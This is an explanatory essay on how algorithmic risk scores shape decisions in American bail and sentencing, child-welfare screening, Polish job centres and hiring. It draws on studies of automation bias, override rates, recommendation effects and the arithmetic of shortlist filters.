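# Algorithmic scores in public policy and hiring: when a model should advise and when it may decide

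## What role a model plays in a decision

An algorithmic score is a number, rank, class or recommendation that a model produces about a person or a case. American courts use scores to estimate whether an arrested person will return for trial. Employment services use them to choose which jobseekers get a place on a support programme, and employers use them to sort applicants. Usually a human formally makes the decision, and many laws and internal policies require this, allowing the model only to inform it.

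A decision can officially be a human's whether the score has almost no influence or effectively settles the outcome. A judge may glance at a score in a file and forget it. A recruiter may never learn that an applicant existed, because the software ranked her 640th and the recruiter stopped reading at 100. To tell such cases apart, one has to ask who holds decision authority, meaning the power to settle the outcome, for each group of people the score affects.

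### From past records to a score

Judges in dozens of US jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when deciding whether, and on what conditions, to release someone before trial. The tool's history appears in the *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness* from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the initiative that helps courts adopt it. In 2013 the philanthropy Arnold Ventures gathered records of 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions. About half were unusable, either because the data had gaps or because the person had stayed in jail, so nobody could know whether they would have come to court. Researchers then looked for facts that correlated with later trouble and kept nine, including age at arrest, a pending charge, earlier convictions and earlier missed hearings.

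Each factor earns points according to how strongly it was associated with the outcome in past records. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, reports that the weights seem to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event, with the results rounded to whole numbers. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, the score for missing court uses four of the nine factors and the score for a new arrest uses seven. Court staff look up the facts, and software adds the points and converts each total to a scale from 1 to 6. A separate flag marks an elevated likelihood of arrest for a violent offence.

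A score made this way describes a group of similar people in the past. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* reports that, in the places where researchers developed and validated the PSA, a score of 1 on each scale corresponded to a success rate of about 90%. So roughly one in ten people with the best possible score still failed, and the score gives no way to identify them. A court that adopts the tool does not know its own rate until it has collected local data. One common measure of how well such tools separate people, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen person who went on to fail had a worse score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing would give 0.5. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools that found values from 0.64 to 0.73, so the scores are useful but far from perfect predictors.

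Hiring scores are produced in more varied ways. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, describes the typical product in *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its March 2026 report on automated recruitment. An applicant writes answers or takes a skills test, an algorithm analyses the material, and the applicant gets a "fit" score based on weights that the recruiter has set for traits such as being adaptable or resourceful. Other tools learn their weights from past data, so the choice of data matters a great deal. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) notes that LinkedIn Recruiter's recommendation algorithm learns from recruiters' choices, since LinkedIn cannot see how well anyone later did the job. A high score from such a model means that recruiters tended to pick similar people, but the model has no data on whether those people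 were good at the work.

### Thresholds, and why a prediction is not yet a decision

A predictive model typically outputs a probability, such as a 35% chance that a defendant will miss court. Before anyone can act on it, somebody has to set a threshold above which a case counts as high risk. The threshold could be 20%, 35% or 45%, and it could be lower for violent crimes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi regard this as a normative choice that data cannot settle.

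Suppose an official thinks a missed hearing is four times as bad as supervising someone who would have turned up anyway, and that supervision works. If p is the probability of a missed hearing, supervision is worth ordering when 4 × p is greater than 1 × (1 − p), or when p is above 20%. An official who thinks the two errors are equally bad gets a threshold of 50%. In general, the threshold is c / (c + m), where c is the harm of a needless intervention and m is the harm of a missed case. The first official would therefore supervise a defendant with a 35% chance of missing the hearing, and the second would not, even though both used the same model and the same record.

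That example depends on the assumption that supervision works, but a forecast of who will fail does not identify who would benefit from help. According to APPR's summary of the research, court reminders can raise appearance rates by about 30 to 50%, while the evidence on monitoring is mixed. In two studies, monitoring was most effective for people at moderate or higher risk of missing court, and either useless or harmful for people at low risk. Studies have not found that monitoring reduces new arrests. If it does not reduce them, even a perfect prediction of re-arrest would be a poor reason to order monitoring.

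Several writers therefore treat prediction and decision as separate tasks. *Uncertainty-aware predictive modeling for fair data-driven decisions* (2022), which uses the profiling of unemployed people as its public example, assigns everything up to the score to the prediction task and everything that turns the score into an action to the decision task. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) uses the example of a bank loan to argue that fairness is a property of the decision rule, because the rule grants or denies the loan and the estimate of repayment alone does not. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) reasonably objects that a deployed prediction is already an intervention, since it changes decisions and, through them, outcomes. The two points are compatible. Separating the tasks shows who is answerable for what, while the objection is a warning that a "red" label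 on a screen usually already depends on a threshold somebody chose.

The PSA makes the two tasks unusually easy to tell apart. Its scores come without a recommendation. A local policy team, typically including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and jail staff, writes a grid called the Release Conditions Matrix, which matches each pair of scores to a presumptive level of release. Costs affect the grid because the number of defendants who can receive intensive supervision depends on the local agency's capacity, as the Bureau of Justice Assistance, an office of the US Department of Justice, points out. Rights affect it too. APPR builds the grid on the principle of the least restrictive conditions and leaves out detention, because statute determines who is eligible for it. The charge may also matter in ways that the score does not capture. A person with no criminal history who faces a first-degree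 violent charge will score very low, so many jurisdictions add guidance for such cases.

Judges may also care about purposes other than forecasting, such as deterrence or retribution. They see things the model has no field for, like remorse, but fatigue and other factors that shouldn't count can also influence them. A hiring manager with an applicant's fit score is in much the same position, and must also consider interview time and discrimination law.

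### Five roles, from background to binding

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) strictly separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. The distinction is useful because organisations tend to describe their systems as predicting or recommending but build them to execute decisions. The table orders the roles by how much authority the model has over the person scored.

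| Role of the score | What the human sees | If the human does nothing | Who can change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background information | The score beside the rest of the file, with no proposed action | The case waits | The human, who sets the outcome from scratch |
| Recommendation | A proposed action, normally with the file | The case waits | The human, by choosing another action |
| Default | The proposed outcome, and the file if they open it | The proposed outcome takes effect | The human, by stepping in |
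| Filter | Only the cases that passed | Removed cases stay removed | Whoever sets the cut-off, or someone who goes looking among the removed cases |
| Binding decision | Nothing before the outcome takes effect | The outcome stands | Someone who hears a complaint or appeal, or whoever rewrites the rule |

PSA scores without a matrix are background information. When the software also prints the release conditions that the matrix attaches to those scores, the judge has a recommendation, and a judge who orders something else overrides it. APPR explicitly states that judges may do this within the law.

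Unlike a recommendation, a default takes effect if nobody responds to it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines the default path of a process as what happens when nobody outside the process intervenes, and calls a person "on the loop" when the process yields a decision without them but they could still stop or alter it. It follows that a person who watches and lets the outcome through has made no causal difference to it, unless the process requires their assent. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives automated credit lending and fraud detection as examples of this arrangement, provided that humans can override the result afterwards. Without that power, the same software belongs in the guideline's top category, with the human out of the loop.

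The line between a recommendation and a default can blur. A presumptive release level is formally a recommendation, since a judge still has to make the order. But APPR also advises jurisdictions to limit the kinds of cases in which judges depart from the presumed level, because departures might otherwise become the norm. There are decent reasons for this, including consistency, which is one of the main purposes of a matrix. Still, if a judge only has to sign to follow the matrix but must justify departing from it, the recommendation has much of the influence of a default.

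Systems that make binding decisions can often approve a case on their own but must refer a possible refusal to a person. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024), a study of migration and asylum systems, describes the rules of ETIAS, the European Union's travel authorisation system for visitors who need no visa. If the automated checks find nothing, the system issues the authorisation. If they produce a hit, a national office handles the application by hand. Norway's immigration directorate does something similar with family residence and citizenship applications, where software completes approvals and caseworkers handle the rest.

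In recruitment, a score that is meant to advise can end up deciding. In a case study from the ICO's report, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green and gives the manager everyone's answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice reads the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The score's role therefore differs by colour. It is background information or a recommendation for a green candidate, but it settles the outcome for a red one, and the manager only confirms the rejection.

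Most employers who spoke to the ICO described their tools as decision support, but the ICO thought the evidence often indicated otherwise. It is uncertain how far this generalises. According to the executive summary of the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, over 30 employers spoke to the regulator voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026, and the exercise was not an audit. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK human-resources and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they fully automated rejections.

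### The arithmetic of a filter

A model used as a filter removes cases before any person looks at them. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, and a model ranks them and shows a recruiter the top 100. The recruiter reads all 100 applications carefully and invites 10 people to interview. The employer can truthfully say that a human made the final choice, but 900 of the 990 rejected applicants (91%) were rejected without anyone opening their applications.

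This figure, the unseen share of rejections, is (N − k) / (N − h), where N is the number of applicants, k the number shown to the recruiter and h the number invited. It doesn't depend on the quality of the model or the diligence of the recruiter. Doubling the shortlist to 200 lowers it to 81%. The recruiter would have to read about half the applications for half the rejections to be made by a person. At two minutes an application, reading all 1,000 takes 33 hours and reading 100 takes a little over three, which is why employers want the filter.

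Real hiring figures give similar shares. In the data behind *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, an average posting drew 233 applicants, of whom about 36 passed screening, 7 passed a first interview, and 2 received an offer. If a model did that screening alone, it would make 197 of the 231 rejections, or 85%. The ICO's *Key findings* describe a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. If its recruiters read only the 1,000 best-scoring applications, the model would make 91% of the rejections.

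The recruiter can correct the model's mistakes only among the applicants it ranks in the top 100. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 applicants would be excellent, and the model puts 30 of them in that group. The recruiter can weed out the weak candidates, fill ten interviews from the 30, and be pleased with the tool, without ever seeing the other 20 excellent applicants. If the employer later retrains the model on the people it hired, the new data won't show how those 20 would have done, much as the PSA's makers could learn nothing from defendants who had stayed in jail.

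A rank also does not show how far apart two people are. The 100th and 101st applicants may be practically equal, but if the cut-off falls between them, a person reads only one of their applications. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, suggests that a tool should recommend only when the evidence separates candidates well enough, and otherwise show a tie, request a missing fact or defer to a person. It also recommends that employers keep hard requirements, such as work authorisation, out of opaque scores and state them openly with their source and override policy. This seems right. The ICO found employers using yes-or-no "kill questions" about the legal right to work. These also filter people out, but an applicant can read the rule and point out a mistake, which is much harder after falling below an undisclosed cut-off on "resourcefulness".

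Binns and Veale argue in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021) that automation early in a process can close off outcomes that no later human input will reopen, and that focusing on the final step distracts from this. Mireille Hildebrandt, reviewing the article for Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship reviews, points out that a process can have human input overall and still decide some people's cases without any.

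### Finding the role in a real workflow

Someone who sets up or judges such a system has to follow a case through it to see what role the model plays, because a job description or a vendor's brochure will rarely show this. They have to ask who sees the score and when, what other evidence and how much time that person has, and what effort or penalty is involved in departing from the score. The answers can matter legally, since Colorado's test of material influence, for example, depends on whether an output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome.

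More people tend to see the score than expected. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) traces vacancies through seven stages at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. The employer sets requirements, and an analyst at the agency turns them into keywords. A platform searches and returns filtered profiles, using matching logic that the agency cannot inspect. The analyst then draws up a shortlist, with no formal protocol and no record of why anyone was included or left out, and the employer interviews. If a jobseeker asked at which stage she had been turned down, it is hard to see how anyone could answer. The person with the most power over her case may not handle cases at all. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a strategic decision-maker, who introduces the system to serve some larger goal,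 from a practical decision-maker, who oversees single cases. The strategic decision-maker normally sets thresholds and shortlist lengths. The ICO holds that designing or configuring a model does not count as human involvement in a particular decision, since it happens long before the applicant applies.

Timing matters because a score can affect how a case is handled before an official opens the file. From 2015 to 2020, the UK Home Office sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and gave applications more or less scrutiny depending on the level. When campaigners challenged the tool as discriminatory, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Officials may have signed the refusals, but Palmiotto reports that applicants of certain nationalities were more likely to be refused and waited longer. An official looks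 differently at a case already marked as suspicious, and probably finds more to question. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case.

The person reviewing a score needs access to other evidence, because the score alone gives them no basis for disagreeing with it. They also need the skill and authority to use that evidence. In the ICO's example of real involvement, a recruiter reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, has CVs and other material available, and then decides on each candidate. According to Palmiotto, European data protection authorities and courts consider whether the reviewer took account of anything besides the score, the reviewer's competence, training and authority, and the organization's reporting lines and chains of approval.

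A manager with four hours to review 500 applications has about 29 seconds for each. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the observation that people often "rubber stamp" a prepared decision because they lack time, context or skills. It adds that people may also follow the computer to limit their own responsibility, a motive that more time would not remove.

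That motive is one reason officials find it hard to depart from a score. An official who follows a low risk score can point to the tool if the defendant re-offends, but one who overrode a high score cannot. Overriding is harder still when forms require a written reason only for disagreement, when a supervisor must sign off, or when officials have productivity targets to meet. A policy that declares the official free to decide doesn't reveal these pressures, but counting overrides helps to show them. The Bureau of Justice Assistance advises courts to track whether defendants receive the level of release and supervision that the matrix suggests, and it expects some overrides.

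### How people respond to advice

Researchers have named three ways in which people mishandle a model's advice. One is automation bias, which means following a model's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. The term covers both acting on a wrong recommendation and missing a problem because the system raised no alarm. The idea came from research on automated aids in aviation, and *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, is an influential early account. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, and that making people accountable to others for their decisions has reduced the bias.

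Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount a model's advice even when that advice is more accurate than the alternative, typically after seeing the model err. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term in a 2015 article on forecasting. Selective adherence means following the advice when it matches one's prior beliefs or stereotypes and ignoring it otherwise. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc proposed the concept in an article on public-sector decisions first published in 2022.

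Selective adherence is the hardest of the three to spot from totals. An official who accepts every high-risk warning about one ethnic group and dismisses every warning about another group of equal size agrees with the model 50% of the time overall, which could pass for healthy independence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. An average effect near zero could occur because judges ignore the score, or because they follow it for some defendants and go against it for others.

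## How advisory scores change the decisions of judges and officials

In 2011 Kentucky changed the advice its judges received but kept the same risk score. Court staff there have scored arrested people for risk since 1976, according to an article from the Minneapolis Fed. Between March 2011 and July 2013 they used a checklist of yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points, with 0 to 5 counting as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Within 24 hours of a booking, a pretrial officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The officer could report the risk level but not the points behind it. The judge then set bail in a few minutes, without seeing the defendant.

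House Bill 463, which took effect in June 2011, required judges to consider the risk level. It recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation had to give a reason, but a couple of words to the officer, such as "flight risk", was enough.

### A reform that faded

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), law professor Megan Stevenson used records of more than a million criminal cases to compare trends before and after the reform. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without having to post money rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. The rise was larger for defendants at low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. Stevenson told the outlet that judges "were going back to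 their prior ways".

The number of people who got out of jail changed much less. If judges had followed every recommendation, the release rate would have risen by 37 percentage points, but it rose by 4, according to *Roadblock to Reform* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2018). The gap between 13 points and 4 presumably consists mostly of defendants whom the reform spared from paying bail, but who would have found the money anyway.

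The law applied to the whole state at once, so a before-and-after comparison has no control group. Under the same bill, which ran to about 150 pages, police also had to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, which changed the mix of people who reached a bail judge. And Kentucky replaced its checklist in July 2013, so some of the fading may reflect a different tool. Even with these limitations, the evidence doesn't support the idea that judges did as they were advised, because about 90% of cases qualified for the lenient recommendation and release changed by only 4 points.

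### What a recommendation adds to a score

A judge who hears "moderate risk, no money bail recommended" receives a forecast and a recommendation together, and most studies cannot separate their effects. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could do so because Kentucky judges had access to risk levels both before and after June 2011, when the recommendations were introduced. The study covers about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, excluding offences for which the new law required police to stop making arrests.

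Albright first compared the change for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who never got a recommendation. Lenient bail, meaning release with no money required, rose by 15 percentage points in the first group relative to the second, an increase of about half from a base of 31%. This estimate may not isolate the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, so some may have started hearing the score and the recommendation on the same day.

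A second comparison uses only defendants near the cut-off. After the reform, a defendant with 13 points had a moderate label and a lenient recommendation, while one with 14 had a high label and no recommendation, although their predicted risk was nearly the same. Defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. Before the reform, when only the label changed at the cut-off, the gap was 6.5 points. The recommendation accounts for the difference of 6.2 points, an increase of almost 40% over the 16% rate among defendants with 14 points.

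To account for judges who had not been hearing the risk levels, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the advice does not. The pattern there implied that judges had used the levels in about 80% of cases before the law, so the old 6.5-point jump understates the label's effect. Dividing it by 0.8 gives about 8 points, which leaves between 4 and 5 for the advice. Albright's final estimate of the advice's share is 30 to 40%. People charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors provide a simpler check. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, so the label added no information, yet lenient bail rose by about 15 points for them too.

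Albright argues that advice can matter even to a judge who already has the forecast, because it reduces the blame the judge gets for a bad outcome. Let p be the chance that a defendant released without money bail will miss court or get arrested again, and M the harm to the judge if that happens. Let q be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and D the harm to the judge from that detention. Leniency harms the judge less when p × M is less than q × D, or when p is below qD/M. With q at 0.5, D at 1 and M at 5, the judge is lenient up to a risk of 10%. If the legislature's recommendation halves the blame the judge gets for a bad outcome, M falls to 2.5 and the judge is lenient up to 20%, even though the forecast is the same.

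Some anecdotes support this explanation. Albright cites New York City judges who routinely announced that they were ordering releases only because the law forced them to, and a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a defendant given low bail, contrary to a risk assessment, killed six people. The Kentucky data are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it, because House Bill 463 also made leniency the option that needed no stated reason. A judge who simply disliked explaining herself would also have become more lenient. Some judges may also have felt that they should respect the legislature's policy.

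Advice can affect decisions even when it is wrong. Albright describes a study of sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in which officials had sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Sentences followed the mistaken figures up or down, with other facts of the case held constant. This is close to a clear demonstration of automation bias, although the recommendations came from a worksheet rather than an automated system.

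### The same advice in different courtrooms

Kentucky's recommendation was identical for everyone with the same score, but judges did not apply it equally. An earlier paper by Albright, which The Intercept covered, found that judges overrode the lenient default for moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. Albright (2024), an earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the reform, low- and moderate-risk defendants of both groups received lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, the white defendants were about 10 points more likely to get it.

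Part of the racial gap in lenient bail comes from the scores, since Black defendants in Kentucky had higher ones on average. Albright calculates that if judges had followed the recommendation in every case, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail. The actual gap was 9.3 points. Human discretion, which many people in the state expected to soften the model's effects, therefore accounted for most of the gap.

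Most of this racial difference comes from differences between judges rather than from selective adherence, in the sense of one judge treating two groups differently. When Albright compared defendants before the same judge, the racial difference in the effect shrank by about three quarters and lost statistical significance. Judges tend to stay in one county, and the Black share of defendants is below 5% in over half of Kentucky's counties but above 30% in a handful. Judges with a larger share of Black defendants responded less to the advice for defendants of all races. For each 10-point rise in that share, the response fell by about 4 points. Stevenson had found much the same in her analysis of release.

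Training individual judges to treat like cases alike would do little about a gap that arises between courthouses. The reason the courthouses differed is still unclear. Albright suggests that a recommendation may give judges less protection from political blame in racially mixed places, but judges there may also differ in experience or in how competitive their re-election races are. The 2025 version of the paper concentrates on the average effect, so the evidence for the racial findings comes from the 2024 draft.

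### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia tried something similar at sentencing. According to *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan's study of Virginia's judges, the state was the first to build risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines so that the lowest-risk drug and property offenders could receive alternatives to custody. In the early 2000s it gave judges one score for diverting low-risk nonviolent offenders from jail or prison and another that permitted longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Judges still decided the sentence in both kinds of case.

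*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just on either side of the score cut-offs. Nonviolent offenders who barely qualified for a diversion recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders who scored just high enough for the guidelines to allow a longer sentence were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up, and their sentences were 34% longer. Although the scores affected sentencing, judges diverted fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders for whom the tool recommended it.

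A comparison at the cut-off describes only people near it, so it cannot show whether sentencing as a whole became harsher or milder. To measure the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders eligible for scoring with ineligible ones, before and after the change. The net effect on incarceration and sentence length for nonviolent offenders was close to zero and precisely estimated. Judges had shifted jail and prison time from people with low scores to people with high ones. If this shift had targeted incarceration better, reoffending should have fallen, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. In the article they later published under the same title (Stevenson and Doleac 2024), they also found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

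Judges had aims besides minimizing reoffending. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gives them high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Introducing the tool raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders, and the length of their sentences by 12%. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increases were 15 percentage points and 53%. By overriding the tool, judges shielded young people from most of its effect but gave up some of its predictive value, and whether that was a mistake depends on the purpose of punishment.

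Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in the published study marriage and employment, as well as age, predicted lenient departures from the advice, while Black defendants received longer sentences than the advice would imply. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities statewide, although their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. Disparities grew in the courts whose judges responded most to the low-risk label, where Black defendants had higher scores and judges sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

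The guidelines let the sex-offender score lengthen sentences but never shorten them, yet after its adoption both incarceration and sentence length fell. Many judges interviewed by Stevenson and Doleac mentioned that a judge faces far worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have. A low score may have given nervous judges a second opinion to point to. Stevenson and Doleac offer this explanation as speculation and call it the Willie Horton hypothesis, after the offender featured in American political advertisements of the 1980s. Albright proposes the same mechanism for Kentucky.

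### The court evidence taken together

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi draw on two wider surveys of the research for their "at most modest" verdict. One pooled 22 observational studies and found that the introduction of risk tools was associated with lower incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63) and lower reoffending (0.85). The first ratio isn't trivial, since it implies that if half of a group would otherwise have gone to jail, about 39% would with the tools. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the researchers rated the evidence as weak. The other survey, which covered 21 articles, found little sign that the tools worsened racial disparities, and its researchers also criticized the quality of the studies. The only randomized field trial with judges, in Dane County, Wisconsin, found no significant change in their error rates.

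"Modest" fairly describes the effect on who is in jail and who commits another offence, but it describes the effect on judges' decisions less well. Lenient bail rose by 30 to 40% at the margin, which is a large response to advice that a judge could dismiss in two words.

The review adds that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance, and that this should calm fears of automation bias in the courts. Frequent overrides show that judges don't follow the tools in every case, but a judge could override half of all recommendations and still accept most of the bad ones.

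### Child protection and job centres

The best-known test of whether officials catch bad scores comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When somebody phones the county's child-welfare hotline, a call worker decides whether to open an investigation. Since 2016, the worker has seen a score from 1 to 20 that the Allegheny Family Screening Tool computes from administrative records. The score estimates how likely the authorities are to later remove the child from home. At the highest scores, an investigation is the default and only a supervisor can waive it. For a time, a technical fault fed wrong values into the live calculation, so workers unknowingly saw scores that were too high or too low.

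De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recomputed what the scores should have been. Workers had changed their behaviour when the tool was introduced, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller's allegation, which was not an input to the model. The study doesn't show how well they would have handled errors that the allegation gave no sign of, such as those where the model and the workers are wrong about a whole class of families in the same way.

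*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of decisions in the same county and drew on interviews with the workers. If the score alone had decided, investigation rates for Black and white children would have differed by 20%. With workers deciding, the difference was 9%. The workers said they weighed the whole situation and allowed for what they believed the tool handled badly. But because the comparison is with a hypothetical county run by the score, it cannot show whether the same workers were fairer with the tool than without it.

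*The Impact of Algorithmic Tools on Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2022) describes a trial that randomized whether the workers screening a report could see a risk score. When workers had the score, fewer children went to hospital with injuries, and racial disparities in contact with the agency narrowed. Records of the workers' discussions suggest that having the score freed them to concentrate on other features of the allegation. They did not achieve these results by investigating the children with the highest scores, so an auditor who counted only agreement with the model would probably have concluded that the tool was failing.

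These workers discuss cases in a team and know things that the model doesn't. Clerks in Poland's job centres had less of both advantages. From 2014 the state sorted unemployed people into three profiles, using answers that a clerk typed in during a short interview, and the profile determined which kinds of help a person could get. Clerks could change the profile, but Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz report in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Clerks had little time, feared trouble with their supervisors, and tended to regard the computer's result as objective. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after the country's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it.

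The Polish figure is the strongest evidence of rubber-stamping in any of these services, but nobody measured how many profiles were wrong. A clerk who records the answers can also influence the profile before the software produces it, and a count of overrides would not include that influence.

Albright also cites Hausman (2024) on American immigration enforcement. When Immigration and Customs Enforcement stopped its risk tool from recommending release, release rates fell by 50%. The agency changed the tool's underlying predictions at the same time, so the drop cannot be attributed to the missing recommendation alone.

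### What experiments add

Field studies show what officials chose but rarely how they reasoned, so Green and Chen ran an experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021). They asked 2,140 members of the public to decide on pretrial release or on government loans, with or without a risk score. The scores changed participants' priorities as well as their estimates of risk. Participants who saw a score in the pretrial task became more sensitive to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. Those who saw one in the loan task became more cautious at any given level of risk and gave 8.3% less aid.

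The score affected both the probability that people compared with the threshold for intervening, c / (c + m), and m, the weight they put on a missed case. An agency that introduces a score to improve its forecasts may therefore also change its policy without a vote. The participants were laypeople doing an online task, with no caseload, legal training or career at stake, so it is uncertain how much of this carries over to judges.

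In one earlier experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, participants who received algorithmic advice changed their prediction in 7% of cases. In another, by Green and Chen (2019), people who received advice were more accurate than a control group but still clearly less accurate than the algorithm alone. One would expect this pattern from algorithm aversion, and the opposite if people rubber-stamped the advice.

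Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made a decision about teachers' jobs using a prediction of each teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, and other evidence that contradicted it. In the first study, of 605 people, participants gave the algorithm's prediction no more weight than the expert's. The second, of 904, repeated that result and found that people followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. Whether that advice came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference.

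The third study, of 1,345 civil servants, again found no special deference to the algorithm, and this time it found no selective adherence either. Shortly before the study, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had revealed that the tax authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly pursued thousands of families, many from ethnic minorities. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had put civil servants on their guard. If so, selective adherence might return as memories of the scandal fade. Trained officials may also be less prone to selective adherence than the public. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because all the participants knew about the scandal.

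### Do officials rubber-stamp scores or ignore them?

Claims about how much scores influence officials usually rest on agreement rates, which combine cases where the score changed the decision with cases where the official would have made the same decision anyway. In Kentucky, judges gave lenient bail to 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants before the state recommended it, and to about 46% afterwards. The recommendation therefore accounted for only about 15 of the 46 percentage points of agreement. Judges still required money bail in about half of the cases where the state had advised against it.

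At the Virginia cut-off, a 6-point difference means that the diversion recommendation kept about 6 of every 100 nonviolent offenders near the line out of custody. The score decided the outcome for those 6. Provided that no judge reacted against the advice, the other 94 would have had the same outcome, jail or no jail, on either side of the line.

Officials in Kentucky and Virginia do respond to scores, since outcomes jump exactly where the advice changes, even though the defendants on either side of that point are nearly the same. Rubber-stamping describes the Polish job centres fairly well, and perhaps the judges who followed miscalculated guidelines, but not American bail and sentencing or the Allegheny hotline.

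*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies from around the world that call for a human to oversee government algorithms, 20 of which restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Green concludes that most research shows people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies make faulty tools look respectable and shift the blame to front-line staff. High override rates don't answer this argument, because Green doubts that people override the right cases. Kentucky's judges, who constantly departed from the advice and widened a racial gap in doing so, are evidence for his view, while the Allegheny workers and the trial by Grimon and Mills are evidence against it. Whether overrides help seems to depend heavily on whether the official has relevant information that the model lacks.

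### Why the results diverge

That kind of knowledge varied a good deal between the settings. A hotline worker has listened to the allegation, but a Kentucky judge had only a short phone call, and Albright's data show how little judges could learn from it. Before the reform, judges gave lenient bail less often as the score rose from 0 to 5, presumably because an almost empty criminal record is obvious within seconds. From 6 to 13, the rate was nearly flat. Judges heard "moderate" for all of these people and could not tell the safest from the riskiest, although the checklist scores separated them.

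Time pressure explains less of officials' reliance on scores than one might expect. Kentucky's judges decided in minutes and overrode the advice in about half of the relevant cases, while Polish clerks, who were also rushed, almost never overrode it. The two groups differed more in how easily they could override the advice than in how much time they had. A judge only had to say two words to a subordinate, whereas a clerk worried about a superior. A judge with a strong habit may also find it quickest, under pressure, to follow that habit.

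Officials who fear bad headlines are likely to follow harsh advice more faithfully than lenient advice, whatever its accuracy, because overriding a high score exposes them to blame. Kentucky elects its judges, and the American Constitution Society, in *ACS Releases Roadblock to Reform* (2018), blames the incentive to look tough on crime for the failure of risk tools to reduce incarceration there and in Virginia. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive partisan election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct barely changed, so following the advice more often did little to improve safety.

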